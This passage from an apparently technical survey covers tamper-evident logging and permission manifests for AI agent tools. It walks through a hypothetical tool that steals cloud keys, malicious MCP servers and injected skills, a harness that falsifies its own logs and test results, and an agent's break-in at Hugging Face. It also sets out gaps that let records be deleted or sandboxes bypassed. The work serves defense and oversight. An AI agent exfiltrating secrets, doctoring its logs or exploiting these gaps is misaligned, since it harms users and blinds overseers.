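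| Recalculates the links and signs again with the key | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Sahu's published test of the simplest case uses two chained receipts for actions by a user called alice. Changing "alice" to "mallory" in the first receipt should invalidate its signature and break the link at the second.

The middle row of the table shows why a chain needs signatures. Anyone can compute a hash, so without signatures an editor could rebuild the chain from record 3 onwards and leave no visible error. In the last row, a dishonest operator holds the key, so only a witness's copy of `h_6` can expose the tampering.

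The drafts differ in what they hash. Sahu's draft hashes the exact bytes of the previous line, including its signature and any fields the verifier doesn't recognise. A verifier can then check the links without canonical JSON, but reformatting the log breaks the chain. Farley's hashes the canonical form of the whole signed receipt, so the links survive reformatting. Both methods include the signature, so re-signing an old receipt with a new key breaks the link to it. xkumakichi's receipts have no link field, so they don't form a chain.

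Chains also depend on a single program writing the records. Sahu notes that two programs adding to the same chain will produce branches that are each valid alone but don't form a single sequence. An agent may run several tools at once, so the simplest solution is probably a separate chain for each run.

### The fields of a behaviour receipt

None of the formats above has everything needed for a comparison with a manifest. The next table lists the fields a behaviour receipt for an agent tool would need, each with the closest field in an existing format.

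| Field | What it holds for release-notes | Closest existing field |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hash | The hash of the code that ran | `subject` in the runtime trace |
| Manifest digest | The hash of the author's permission list | None |
| Policy digest | The hash of the operator's rules | `policy_digest` in Farley's draft |
| Run identifier | A random value for this run | `monitoredProcess` in the runtime trace |
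| Observer identity | The observer's name, version and configuration | `monitor` in the runtime trace |
| Coverage | The kinds of event the observer watched, and how | `tracePolicy`, in part |
| Events | The six events, in order | `monitorLog` in the runtime trace |
| Dropped events | How many events the observer lost | None |
| Outcome | How the run ended | `success` in Sahu's draft |

If the operator chooses a random run identifier before the run starts, nobody can present last week's clean receipt as today's. The identifier also distinguishes runs that would otherwise look the same. xkumakichi points out that two calls with identical values in every field, down to the millisecond, produce identical signatures.

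Readers need the coverage field and the count of dropped events to interpret the absence of events from the list. If a receipt shows no file events, the tool may have opened no files, the observer may not have been watching files, or the observer may have lost the events under load, as most of the recorders that Houssel and colleagues tested did. An observer that can't count its dropped events should record the count as "unknown" instead of zero. The coverage field should also state whether the observer recorded attempts or results, and whether it paused the tool while hashing files.

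Each event needs a common format too, which the runtime trace lacks for processes and connections. Event 5 might look like this:

```json
{"address":"203.0.113.7","kind":"connect","name":null,"number":5,"port":443,"process":4127,"result":"connected"}
```

In event 4, `name` would be `api.example.com`, which a program could match with the manifest. Here `name` is empty because the observer detected no name lookup that returned this address. A file event would need to record a path, a hash, and whether the tool read or wrote the file.

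The observer's identity is only a claim, because a signer can name an observer that wasn't running. Hardware attestation, in which the processor signs evidence of what software it has loaded, could support the claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes an open specification for agent records that takes this approach.

The list contains no field for whether the run complied with the manifest. cicd-sensor's result combines how a job ended with whether it broke a rule. These are better kept separate, because an operator who later tightens the policy may want to check old runs against it, and changing a receipt would invalidate its signature. Farley had a similar problem with a field that named the software used to verify a receipt, and removed it from the latest version. Compliance findings belong in a separate report that gives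 the receipt's hash and is signed by the verifier. That report would mark events 3 and 5, which the receipt only lists, as violations.

### One signature per event or per run

An observer can sign each event as it happens or sign once at the end. Signing each event protects the early part of a run. If release-notes gained administrator rights after event 3 and took over the observer's files, it could delete the record of event 3 but couldn't alter that record undetected without the key. The signatures take little storage. The planted attack in the AgentSight paper produced 521 events before merging, so signing each one at 64 bytes per signature would add about 33 kilobytes.

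The greater drawback of signing during the run is that the key must stay available on the machine running the suspicious tool. An attacker with administrator rights might also take the key. Signing once at the end allows the key to be kept elsewhere, as in cicd-sensor's separate signing job. But the records are unprotected until the run ends, and a crash may leave no signed receipt.

With a chain, one signature protects all six events. The signer signs the header fields, the number of events and the last hash, `h_6`. Any later edit changes `h_6` or breaks a link leading to it. For long runs, the observer could send the current count and hash to a separate signer every few seconds. An attacker could then rewrite only the events recorded since the last signature. This seems a reasonable default for agent tools, since most runs are short and the key never has to be on the same machine as the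 tool.

### Hiding a path or an address

A behaviour receipt can expose a lot about the user. File paths may include the names of clients or unreleased products, and command lines may contain passwords. In the Tetragon example, one process's arguments include part of a shell script, encoded but easy to decode. Sahu and Farley tell developers to keep such content out of receipts, and Sahu suggests recording a hash where the receipt must refer to it.

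A plain hash doesn't hide a value that someone can guess, because, as xkumakichi warns, anyone can hash the guess and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. The path `~/.aws/credentials` is easy to guess because it is the same on millions of computers. Someone with a list of a company's staff can guess their email addresses. There are about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes per second could try them all in under five seconds.

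Toraman's solution is a keyed hash, which also takes a secret key as input. Without the key, outsiders can't test their guesses, but they can't verify a correct value either. The same path gives the same result every time, so a reader can tell that two runs opened the same file without knowing which file it was. If the operator destroys the key, nobody can confirm what the hashes represent.

Farley's optional method adds a separate salt, a random value of at least 16 bytes, to each field before hashing. No one can then confirm a guessed path without also guessing its salt. The operator can reveal one field by sharing its value and salt, without exposing the others.

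The salted hashes form a Merkle tree. The software combines them in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains, and the signed receipt contains the root. Farley designed this for the fields of a call receipt, but it would work for events too. With six events, the tree joins the first four on one side and the last two on the other. To prove that event 5 belongs to the receipt, the operator reveals it with two hashes, one for event 6 and one for the first four events combined. With a simple chain, the operator would also have to reveal event 6, because the verifier needs that record to calculate `h_6`.

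This would let an operator show events 3 and 5 to a security researcher without disclosing the repository's file names. It would also let a dishonest operator show the four permitted events and withhold the other two. The signed event count gives some protection, since a reader who receives four of the six events knows that two are missing.

Anyone comparing the run with the manifest still needs to see the actual paths and addresses. The operator can make the comparison on the full record and share a redacted version, but outsiders then have to trust the operator's result for every hidden event. Stella Ops' *Execution Evidence Predicate Contract* (2026) avoids guessable hashes by keeping only a coarse summary of system-call families and counts. For the release-notes run, this summary would show some file and network activity, both of which the manifest allows.

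## PunkGo, halo-record and receiver-signed receipts: detecting missing records

An operator who holds the signing key can leave out a record, or delete it later and re-sign the rest, and the log will still verify. To detect the missing record, someone outside the operator's control needs independent information about the log or the events.

### Deleting a record from a five-record log

Suppose release-notes runs once a day from Monday to Friday, and the operator links the five signed receipts in a hash chain. On Wednesday the tool read the cloud keys, so the operator wants to remove that day's receipt, record 3. Each evening, a witness stores the number of records and the latest hash. The table shows what a verifier finds the following week.

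| What the operator does | Checking the log alone | Comparing it with the witness's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes record 3 and changes nothing else | Link fails at the next record | Count differs, latest hash matches |
| Deletes record 3, then relinks and re-signs the later records | Passes | Count and hash differ |
| Cuts off records 3, 4 and 5 | Passes | Count and hash differ |
| Replaces record 3 with a harmless one and re-signs | Passes | Count matches, hash differs |
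| Never writes a record on Wednesday | Passes | Both match |

If the operator never writes Wednesday's record, the witness stores a count of four on Friday, which matches the four records in the log. No witness of this kind can detect the omission, because it only receives information about records that were written.

If the witness stored a copy only on Fridays, the operator could remove Wednesday's record on Thursday without anyone noticing. The operator could also stop sending updates, so the witness should expect them on a fixed schedule and treat a missed one as a warning. When the log has grown to eight records, a verifier can still use the stored count to find record 5 and check its hash against the witness's copy.

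*halo-record*, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, is a simple version of this design. It wraps an agent, writes one line per tool call, model call, data access or approval, and links the lines in a hash chain. The optional witness receives only the number of lines and the latest hash, so the contents never leave the operator's machines.

The chain has no signatures, so anyone who can edit the file can also recompute the later hashes. The project's slogan, an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit", is therefore true only for records that an outside witness has already covered. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a witness that the vendor runs proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

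Kuan's launch post, *Show HN*, says the chain alone "proves integrity, not completeness". The package's documentation is less careful about the witness. It says an operator might never write a record, and offers the witness as the remedy, with a command that returns a "completeness verdict". The witness can show that nobody removed a record it had counted, but the case in the last row of the table would still get a clean verdict.

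*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors its log on a blockchain instead of with a chosen witness, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. *HANSARD* (2026) can detect some missing records because components outside the agent number each event as it passes through them. If someone drops event 3, the jump from 2 to 4 is visible. But these components sit on channels such as model requests, tool calls and messages between agents. If a tool opens a file while handling a call, that event doesn't pass through them, so it gets no number and leaves no gap.

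### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Checking a long chain is slow because proving that a record belongs to it requires every later record. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree. It assumes an untrusted logger, which auditors challenge to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier.

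It is a Merkle tree, like the one in Farley's redaction method, and it makes both proofs short. With `a1` as the hash of record 1, and so on, the roots for five and eight records are:

```
root_5 = H(H(H(a1,a2), H(a3,a4)), a5)
root_8 = H(H(H(a1,a2), H(a3,a4)), H(H(a5,a6), H(a7,a8)))
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 3 in the five-record log, the operator supplies `a4`, `H(a1,a2)` and `a5`. The verifier hashes record 3 to get `a3`, combines it with the supplied hashes in order, and checks that the result equals `root_5`.

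A consistency proof shows that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose a witness stored `root_5` and the log now has eight records. The operator supplies four hashes: the combined hash of records 1 to 4, `a5`, `a6`, and `H(a7,a8)`. The first two must give `root_5`, and all four together must give `root_8`. If the operator removed record 3, the combined hash of the first four records changes, so no set of hashes will produce both the witness's old root and the new one.

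Doubling the number of records in the log adds only about one hash to a proof. Crosby and Wallach report that their implementation handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second on 2009 hardware. The proofs help only if someone asks for them, because an operator whose log nobody audits can rewrite a tree as freely as a chain.

A dishonest operator could also keep two trees, one with record 3 for the security team and one without it for the customer. Each tree would pass every check on its own. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the problem to Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, which asked clients to compare the roots they received but left the method for later. *NovaFabric* instead has several independent witnesses sign each root before a client accepts it. The operator would then need enough witnesses to sign two different roots for the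 same log size.

### How PunkGo logs an agent's actions

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang's software, PunkGo, keeps a Merkle log of agent actions. Zhang calls it a "sovereignty kernel", but it is an ordinary program that runs outside the operating system's kernel.

An agent submits each action to PunkGo as one of four types: observe, create, mutate or execute. PunkGo checks whether the agent has permission to change the target and enough energy, Zhang's term for a budget that limits how much one agent can do. It then adds the action to the log and returns a receipt with the record's position and hash. The user can set rules that hold certain actions until a person approves them.

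In one test, Zhang logged five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The new hash no longer matched the tree, and the inclusion proof failed. This check works only if the verifier has the original root. Zhang assumes that the PunkGo program and the hardware are trustworthy, and does not defend against anyone with administrator rights, who could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export its roots for an outside party to store, but it doesn't yet publish them anywhere. This may be good enough on a personal computer where only the owner needs convincing, but it would not convince a customer or a court.

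The larger gap for behaviour receipts is that PunkGo records actions but doesn't perform them. For an `execute` action, the agent runs the program itself and then submits hashes of the input and output with an exit code. PunkGo checks that these fields have the right format, but not that they match what happened. Zhang acknowledges that the log holds what agents claim to have done. If release-notes reads the credentials file without telling PunkGo, the log won't show it. Zhang suggests comparing the log with eBPF traces in future work, which would require a way to match system calls to agent actions.

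Zhang's formal guarantee of completeness therefore covers only actions that agents submit, that pass the permission check and that fit within the energy budget. In another test, PunkGo logged 15 permitted actions and left out 5 forbidden ones, as designed. Someone investigating a suspicious agent would probably be most interested in the five forbidden attempts. Zhang argues that probing is self-limiting because each attempt uses energy. But PunkGo checks permissions before it reserves any energy, so it isn't clear that a rejected attempt uses any. PunkGo could be extended to log rejections.

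PunkGo adds little overhead in personal use. On a desktop computer, logging took a median of about 0.7 milliseconds for an `observe` action and 1.3 milliseconds for the other types, and PunkGo handled roughly 400 actions per second. An inclusion proof from a log of 10,000 records is 448 bytes. Producing it took 19 milliseconds because the current version first loads every hash in the tree, which also made a test with 100,000 records impractical. An agent that performs a few thousand actions a day won't reach these limits soon, but a recorder of raw kernel events might reach them within minutes.

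### Comparing the log with a second record

Auditors of company accounts have long asked separately whether the recorded events took place and whether every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. The test for completeness compares the agent's log, in both directions, with a record that neither the agent nor its operators write.

Zhao's example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the agent's account. The valid signature therefore doesn't prove the log is complete. A person might have sent the fourth email from the same account, so the verdict on it is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. Zhao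 invented the case for teaching and reports no trial of the method.

Zhao also gives a short proof that signatures alone can't settle a claim of this kind. Two histories can have identical signed logs even if the agent did only what the log records in the first, and also broke the rule without recording it in the second. Anyone who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, and "the claim is true" would be wrong in the second.

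The proof implies that clean receipts need much stronger evidence about coverage than incriminating ones. One trustworthy record of event 3 is enough to show that release-notes went beyond its manifest. A receipt with no such event shows compliance only if the observer would have caught every violation.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the comparison on real agent software. They altered a harness, the program that runs an agent's loop, calls its tools and writes its log. In 28 runs, the altered harness either omitted the model's reply from the log or added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain verified every time, but a separate ledger, written by a process the harness couldn't control, revealed the tampering in all 28 runs.

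The ledger records the messages between harness and model, each program that starts and each file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the log, flagging items missing from the log as omissions and items found only in the log as inventions or edits. In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the 84 runs. The method found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs.

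It also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 logs in that test lacked calls the model had made, though nothing in those logs looked wrong. Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for the comparison. Of the three language models used as reviewers, one flagged 85% of altered logs but also 42% of genuine ones, and the other two caught only 49% of altered logs. Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework itself.

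The ledger has to record what happens on the machine as well as the messages. In another experiment, a program changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the message ledger also contained the false result. The exit code of the test process revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. A malicious tool could return false results to its agent in the same way. This ledger lists changes to files but not reads, so it would still miss event 3 of the release-notes run. An eBPF observer that records file opens would fill that gap.

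If one operator controls both records, comparing them can reveal accidental losses, but the operator can edit the two to match. Dai and colleagues checked for such edits by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. Few users of local tools have a third party that keeps a similar record of file access.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to work from incomplete records after an autonomous agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. A later technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counted about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", taken from the agent's own logs on a sandbox it had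 used. The second wording is safer because a count of recovered actions doesn't show how many are missing.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, asks the services an agent contacts to keep the second record. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent's owner gets receipts that neither the agent nor its operator can forge:

1. The agent calls a service and presents an access token, which contains the owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature prevents anyone from swapping in a different key.
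2. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and sends it to a public Merkle log.
4. The owner searches the log for receipts that match the token, then verifies and decrypts them.

The log also gives each receipt a more reliable timestamp. Someone who steals a service's signing key can backdate the time inside a receipt, but not the time at which the log accepted it. Sello uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt was issued before the key was revoked.

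Receipts take little computation to create and check. On a laptop, creating one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A complete signed receipt takes up 467 bytes. The timings exclude sending the receipt to a real public log, because Figuera used a simulated one.

For the release-notes run, `api.example.com` could sign a receipt for event 4. If the local behaviour receipt didn't record that connection, the owner would know that the observer had missed something. Nobody would sign for event 3, because reading a local file involves no outside service. The machine at 203.0.113.7 received whatever was sent in event 5, but if it belongs to the thief, it won't issue a receipt. So the method covers honest services well but provides little evidence about events 3 and 5, which matter most here. It is more useful when a tool misuses a legitimate service. For example,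 a mail provider could list each message's recipients in its receipts, including any hidden recipient the agent never requested.

Figuera counts MCP servers among the services that could sign receipts. That works for a server run by an established company, but not for a local server under suspicion. Figuera also acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator, and that an agent leaves no receipts if it contacts no participating service, so the owner can't tell whether it was idle or working unrecorded.

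The owner may not receive every receipt that exists. If 20 receipts match a token and the log returns only 10, all 10 will verify, so verification won't reveal that the others are missing. The owner could download the whole log and search it, or ask services to send receipts to several logs. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but Sello doesn't yet specify this.

The main obstacle is that services have to take part. Figuera puts current adoption at "zero" and says services have no reason to issue receipts today, though regulation or a link to payments might change that.

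### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Developers of logging tools often cite Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The article, as adopted in 2024, doesn't appear to require hashes, signatures or tamper evidence. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Zhang notes that a separate article requires the logs to be kept for at least six months.

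The duty doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed the start date of 2 August 2026 that Zhang gave in February 2026. According to Zhao, the amended law applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. Many agents will fall outside both groups, because the classification depends on what a system is used for.

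Some vendors claim more than this. *Audit Trail*, a product page for a hash-chained log, says the log "satisfies" Article 12 and makes any tampering "immediately detectable". A hash chain can't satisfy the article by itself, because the article concerns which events a system can record, and an intact chain may contain too few of them. The tampering claim is also wrong, because the product computes its hashes with a secret key, and an operator who holds that key can rebuild the chain after an edit. The page warns that an attacker with the key could forge valid hashes.

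An IETF working-group draft on agent identity uses stricter wording than Article 12, saying that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but Zhao points out that such a draft creates no legal duty. A European standard on AI logging, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September 2026. An operator may have good reasons to chain and sign its logs before the standard is approved, but Article 12 does not require it.

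## AgentBound and SkillGuard: writing a manifest that can be checked

Even a complete, signed list of events has to be compared with a manifest to show that a tool did anything wrong, and the result depends on how specific the manifest is. If the release-notes manifest allowed "network access" instead of `api.example.com`, it would permit the connection to 203.0.113.7. Allowing "file access" would likewise permit reading the cloud keys. Researchers have tested two manifest systems on real tools: AgentBound for MCP servers and SkillGuard for agent skills.

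### AgentBound's permissions and sandbox

AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, consists of a manifest format called AgentManifest and a sandbox called AgentBox. A later version, *AgentBound Securing Execution Boundaries of AI Agents* (2026), was on the programme of a software engineering conference in July 2026.

The format is based on Android's, in which an app declares which phone features it needs. Bühler and colleagues removed permissions that agents don't need, such as access to contacts, and checked the rest against the access controls in macOS. They also split some permissions, so that reading the clipboard is separate from writing to it. The final list has 18 permissions.

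| Category | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to it |

A manifest is a JSON file that briefly describes the server and lists the permissions it needs. A server that fetches web pages, for example, needs only `mcp.ac.network.client`, the permission for outgoing connections.

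These permissions are general, so before the server runs, the user must specify in a dialog which directory it may use, whether it may write there, and which web address it may contact. An author whose server always contacts the same host can put that host in the manifest. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't include, AgentBox aborts the run.

AgentBox runs each server in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and network settings. The server starts with no access. AgentBox then adds the approved directories and environment variables, and a firewall blocks outgoing connections except to approved hosts. Docker shares a directory as either read-only or read-write, so a server that may write to a directory can normally delete files there too, even if its manifest doesn't declare delete permission.

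### Why the manifest has to name a host

The altered Google Maps server connects to 35.34.36.78 instead of `maps.googleapis.com`. Both connections require the same permission, `mcp.ac.network.client`, so a manifest with only that permission would allow the attack. AgentBox blocked the connection because the approved host was Google's.

However, the firewall filters by IP address rather than host name. When the container starts, AgentBox looks up each approved name and allows the IP addresses it gets back. Even if the user approved one exact web address, the firewall would also allow any other site at the same IP address. If the approved host later moves to a new IP address, the firewall will probably block legitimate traffic. Bühler and colleagues considered filtering by name, but judged the available systems too heavy for a sandbox on a personal computer.

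Another gap is that the container downloads and installs the server's package from a public registry before the firewall starts, while the network is still open. Packages can run their own code during installation, and Docker normally attaches shared directories and environment variables when a container starts. A malicious package might therefore be able to read approved files and send them anywhere. A behaviour receipt should cover the installation as well as the run.

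### Generating manifests from source code

Most MCP servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could write one. From a directory of about 6,000 servers, they took the 296 with the most GitHub stars that they could download. A small model drafted five manifests for each server from its code and documentation, and a larger model merged them. Doing this twice, once with their own permission list and once with Android's, cost $99.25.

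Of the manifests that used AgentBound's list, 83.1% included permission to make outgoing connections, 79.6% to read environment variables, 74.1% to read files and 49.3% to write files. At this level of detail, most servers request much the same access. Two of these permissions, reading files and making outgoing connections, are enough for release-notes to steal the cloud keys.

Bühler and colleagues then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. The developers of 71 servers never replied. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest as it was, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to be the 17 acceptances out of 21 final answers, so we can infer little from it about the servers whose developers didn't reply. No developer named a missing permission. One pointed out that the server never read local files, and another wanted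 access limited to the environment variables the server used.

As a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 permissions, or 96.4%. That figure makes the agreement look better than it is, because it counts every case where both manifests left out an obviously irrelevant permission, such as the camera. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. The models omitted 23 permissions that the researchers had included and added 6 that they hadn't. When someone compares a run with the manifest, an omitted permission would cause a false alarm, and an unnecessary one could hide a real violation.

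The developers reviewed only the general permissions, without hosts or directories. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model can write a manifest specific enough to catch the altered Google Maps server.

### The attacks AgentBox stopped

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals an SSH key. It succeeded without a sandbox. When the network was blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. When file access was restricted too, it couldn't read the key.

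The next tests used four servers from a public dataset. AgentBox blocked the Google Maps server and a weather server that also changed its host. It didn't stop a time server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The agent makes those transfers with a different tool, which would still contact its usual service but with the attacker's account as the recipient. AgentBox also didn't stop an SQL injection, in which crafted input changes a database query, because the server is allowed to use its database.

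In tests on another ten deliberately vulnerable servers, AgentBox could prevent attacks that changed files, ran commands or contacted unapproved hosts, but it could not prevent two that only fed instructions to the model. Overall, Bühler and colleagues count nine attacks on the computer or network and report that AgentBox can prevent all nine. The sample is small, and they wrote the manifests for the ten vulnerable servers themselves during testing. An operator who doesn't know what the attack is might approve broader access.

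The sandbox has little effect on speed. File, network and environment operations took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on macOS and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian Linux. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, not counting the time to download its package.

### SkillGuard's manifests for agent skills

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to skills. Each manifest entry lists a capability, such as reading a file or posting data to the web, and whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also include constraints, such as restricting the skill to files in the current workspace.

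SkillGuard checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. Coding agents use different names for similar tools, so SkillGuard first translates the call into one of its own capabilities. Shell commands are harder to check because a single command can read files, install software and contact a server. For these, a second agent reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and lists the capabilities they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

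In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained an extra instruction to run `file_backup.py`, a script that sends the document to an attacker. The analysis found that the script posts data to the web, which the manifest didn't allow, so SkillGuard blocked it. This analysis predicts what a script will do from its code, so a script that disguises what it does might mislead the second agent. A kernel observer would record the connection itself.

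Pan and colleagues ran 50 skills from SkillInject with three coding agents. SkillInject is a public benchmark by other researchers that pairs safe skills with versions containing malicious instructions. Some of these instructions blended in with the rest of the skill and others were obvious. The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of 50 runs per agent.

| Agent | Disguised, no SkillGuard | Disguised, SkillGuard | Obvious, no SkillGuard | Obvious, SkillGuard |
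|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 | 27 | 28 | 18 |
| Codex CLI | 12 | 3 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total of 150 | 53 | 31 | 55 | 27 |

SkillGuard reduced the number of successful attacks by about half when the attacks were obvious and by about two fifths when they were disguised. The test automatically approved every permission in the manifest, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks.

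SkillGuard also blocked some legitimate work. In the runs with disguised attacks, the agents completed 108 of 124 legitimate tasks without it and 100 with it. The whole drop was on Codex CLI, which went from 40 of 41 tasks to 32. Losing a fifth of completed tasks would probably lead many users to switch the protection off, though Pan and colleagues call the decrease slight.

Many of the attacks that still succeeded used permissions the skill already had. One told an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, which needs the same permissions as sending ordinary mail. Another told the document skill to replace politically sensitive words, which needs only permission to read and write files. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting network permissions to particular domains or web addresses. That would help against uploads to unknown servers, but the forwarded emails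 would presumably go through the email service the skill is supposed to use.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether their vocabulary is broad enough. In 1,260 skills, they found 1,408 mentions of a resource, such as a file or a web service, and all but one fitted a category already on their list. But high coverage is easier with broad categories. "File" covers both the repository and `~/.aws/credentials`, so a manifest also needs paths and hosts.

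### Proving before a run that a skill stays within its manifest

Another approach is to analyse a skill's code and prove that it can't exceed its manifest. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes a tool called SkillFortify that does this for eight types of resource, including files, the network and the shell. Each has four levels of access, in the order `NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN`. SkillFortify infers the levels from the skill's contents. A web address implies at least `READ` for the network, for example, and an HTTP POST request implies at least `WRITE`. It then compares them with the declared levels:

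```
violations = { resource r : inferred(r) > declared(r) }
```

Bhardwaj proves that if this set is empty, the operations SkillFortify extracted from the skill can't exceed the declared levels. This guarantee would not help with the release-notes run, because the levels don't distinguish one file or host from another. Suppose the tool declares `WRITE` for files and the network, along with permission to run commands. Reading the credentials file needs only `READ`, and the second connection needs at most `WRITE`, so the set is empty.

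The guarantee also excludes operations that SkillFortify can't extract, such as a command the skill assembles while running or a web address it reads from a file. If a skill hides an address the way the altered Google Maps server does, the proof therefore might not cover that address.

On a benchmark of 540 generated skills, SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones and none of the harmless ones. All 250 detections came from searching for known dangerous patterns, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the proof. Bhardwaj expects harmless skills from real installations to be a harder test, because they often run commands and use the network.

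Static analysis is also limited when a model chooses the calls. If a tool accepts a file path as an argument, its code doesn't show which file it will read. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, therefore checks a skill's scripts and the model's tool calls separately. Static analysis estimates the scripts' effects from their code. Because the model could request anything, a checkpoint refuses any tool call whose capability isn't in the manifest.

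Metere's static method is deliberately cautious. If a script starts another program that nobody has analysed, the method treats that program as capable of anything, and the skill fails the check. The method also compares specific paths and hosts. In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages declares that it will contact hosts under `example.com` and read from a cache folder. The analysis finds that the skill also writes to the folder. Leaving this out of the manifest is harmless, but such a mismatch should be visible.

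Metere defines containment to mean that every capability a model requests is in the manifest, including requests the system refuses. The method can't guarantee this, because the checkpoint can only stop a forbidden request from taking effect, not prevent the model from making it. The formal definition also compares capabilities only by name, so connections to two different hosts count as the same capability. The released software searches scripts for text patterns, which is weaker than the analysis the proof assumes.

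These checks can find problems before installation, but they don't replace observing the run.

### A manifest for release-notes

grith proposes a manifest format that names paths, programs, hosts with ports, and secrets. It isn't part of the current skill format, whose `allowed-tools` field has no place for such limits. A manifest for release-notes in the same style could look like this:

```yaml
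requested-permissions:
  filesystem:
    read:
      - '${workspace}/**'
    write:
      - '${workspace}/notes.md'
  process:
    spawn:
      - '/usr/bin/git'
  network:
    connect:
      - 'api.example.com:443'
  secrets:
    use: []
```

`${workspace}` stands for the repository's folder, which differs between users. The operator sets it before the run, much as an AgentBound user chooses a directory in the dialog. Setting it to the home directory would allow access to the cloud keys, so the report on the run should state which folder was used.

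Secrets need separate treatment because many tools receive them in environment variables. The operating system copies these variables into a program's memory when the program starts, so reading one later involves no system call that a kernel observer could detect. The practical solution is to pass the tool only the variables it needs, as AgentBox does, and list their names but not their values in the receipt.

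### Comparing the run with the manifest

With specific entries on one side and recorded events on the other, software can make the comparison in five steps:

1. **Normalise paths and hosts.** Convert each path to the full path of the file the tool actually opened. Match each IP address to the name the tool looked up to get it, and keep the port.
2. **Attribute each event.** Keep events from the tool and every program it started. If the source of an event is uncertain, list it separately.
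3. **Remove documented background.** Set aside routine events, such as loading system libraries, that match a published list. They stay in the receipt.
4. **Match the remaining events.** Look in both the manifest and the policy for an entry with the same action and the same file, program or host.
5. **Report the result.** List every event that the manifest or the policy doesn't cover, and every permission the tool didn't use.

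If `M` is the manifest, `P` the policy and `E` the events left after step 3, the two lists are:

```
violations = { e in E : M does not cover e, or P does not cover e }
unused     = { m in M : m covers no event in E }
```

The first formula resembles Bhardwaj's, but it compares individual events instead of resource types. The report should also state whether the manifest or the policy lacked an entry. An event missing from the manifest suggests a problem with the tool or its documentation. If the event is missing only from the policy, the author declared the access and the operator refused it.

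Suppose a user, Ana, runs release-notes on a repository in `/home/ana/project`, and her policy grants everything in the manifest. The table shows the six events, with some of the background activity a real recording would contain.

| Event | What the observer recorded | After normalising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Read `/usr/lib/libssl.so.3` | Unchanged | Background |
| 1 | Read `src/../CHANGES.md` | `/home/ana/project/CHANGES.md` | Covered |
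| 2 | Started `/usr/bin/git` | Unchanged | Covered |
| – | `git` read `/home/ana/.gitconfig` | Unchanged | Background |
| 3 | Read `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` | Unchanged | Violation |
| – | Looked up `api.example.com`, got 198.51.100.20 | Unchanged | Background |
| 4 | Connected to 198.51.100.20:443 | `api.example.com:443` | Covered |
| 5 | Connected to 203.0.113.7:443 | No name found | Violation |
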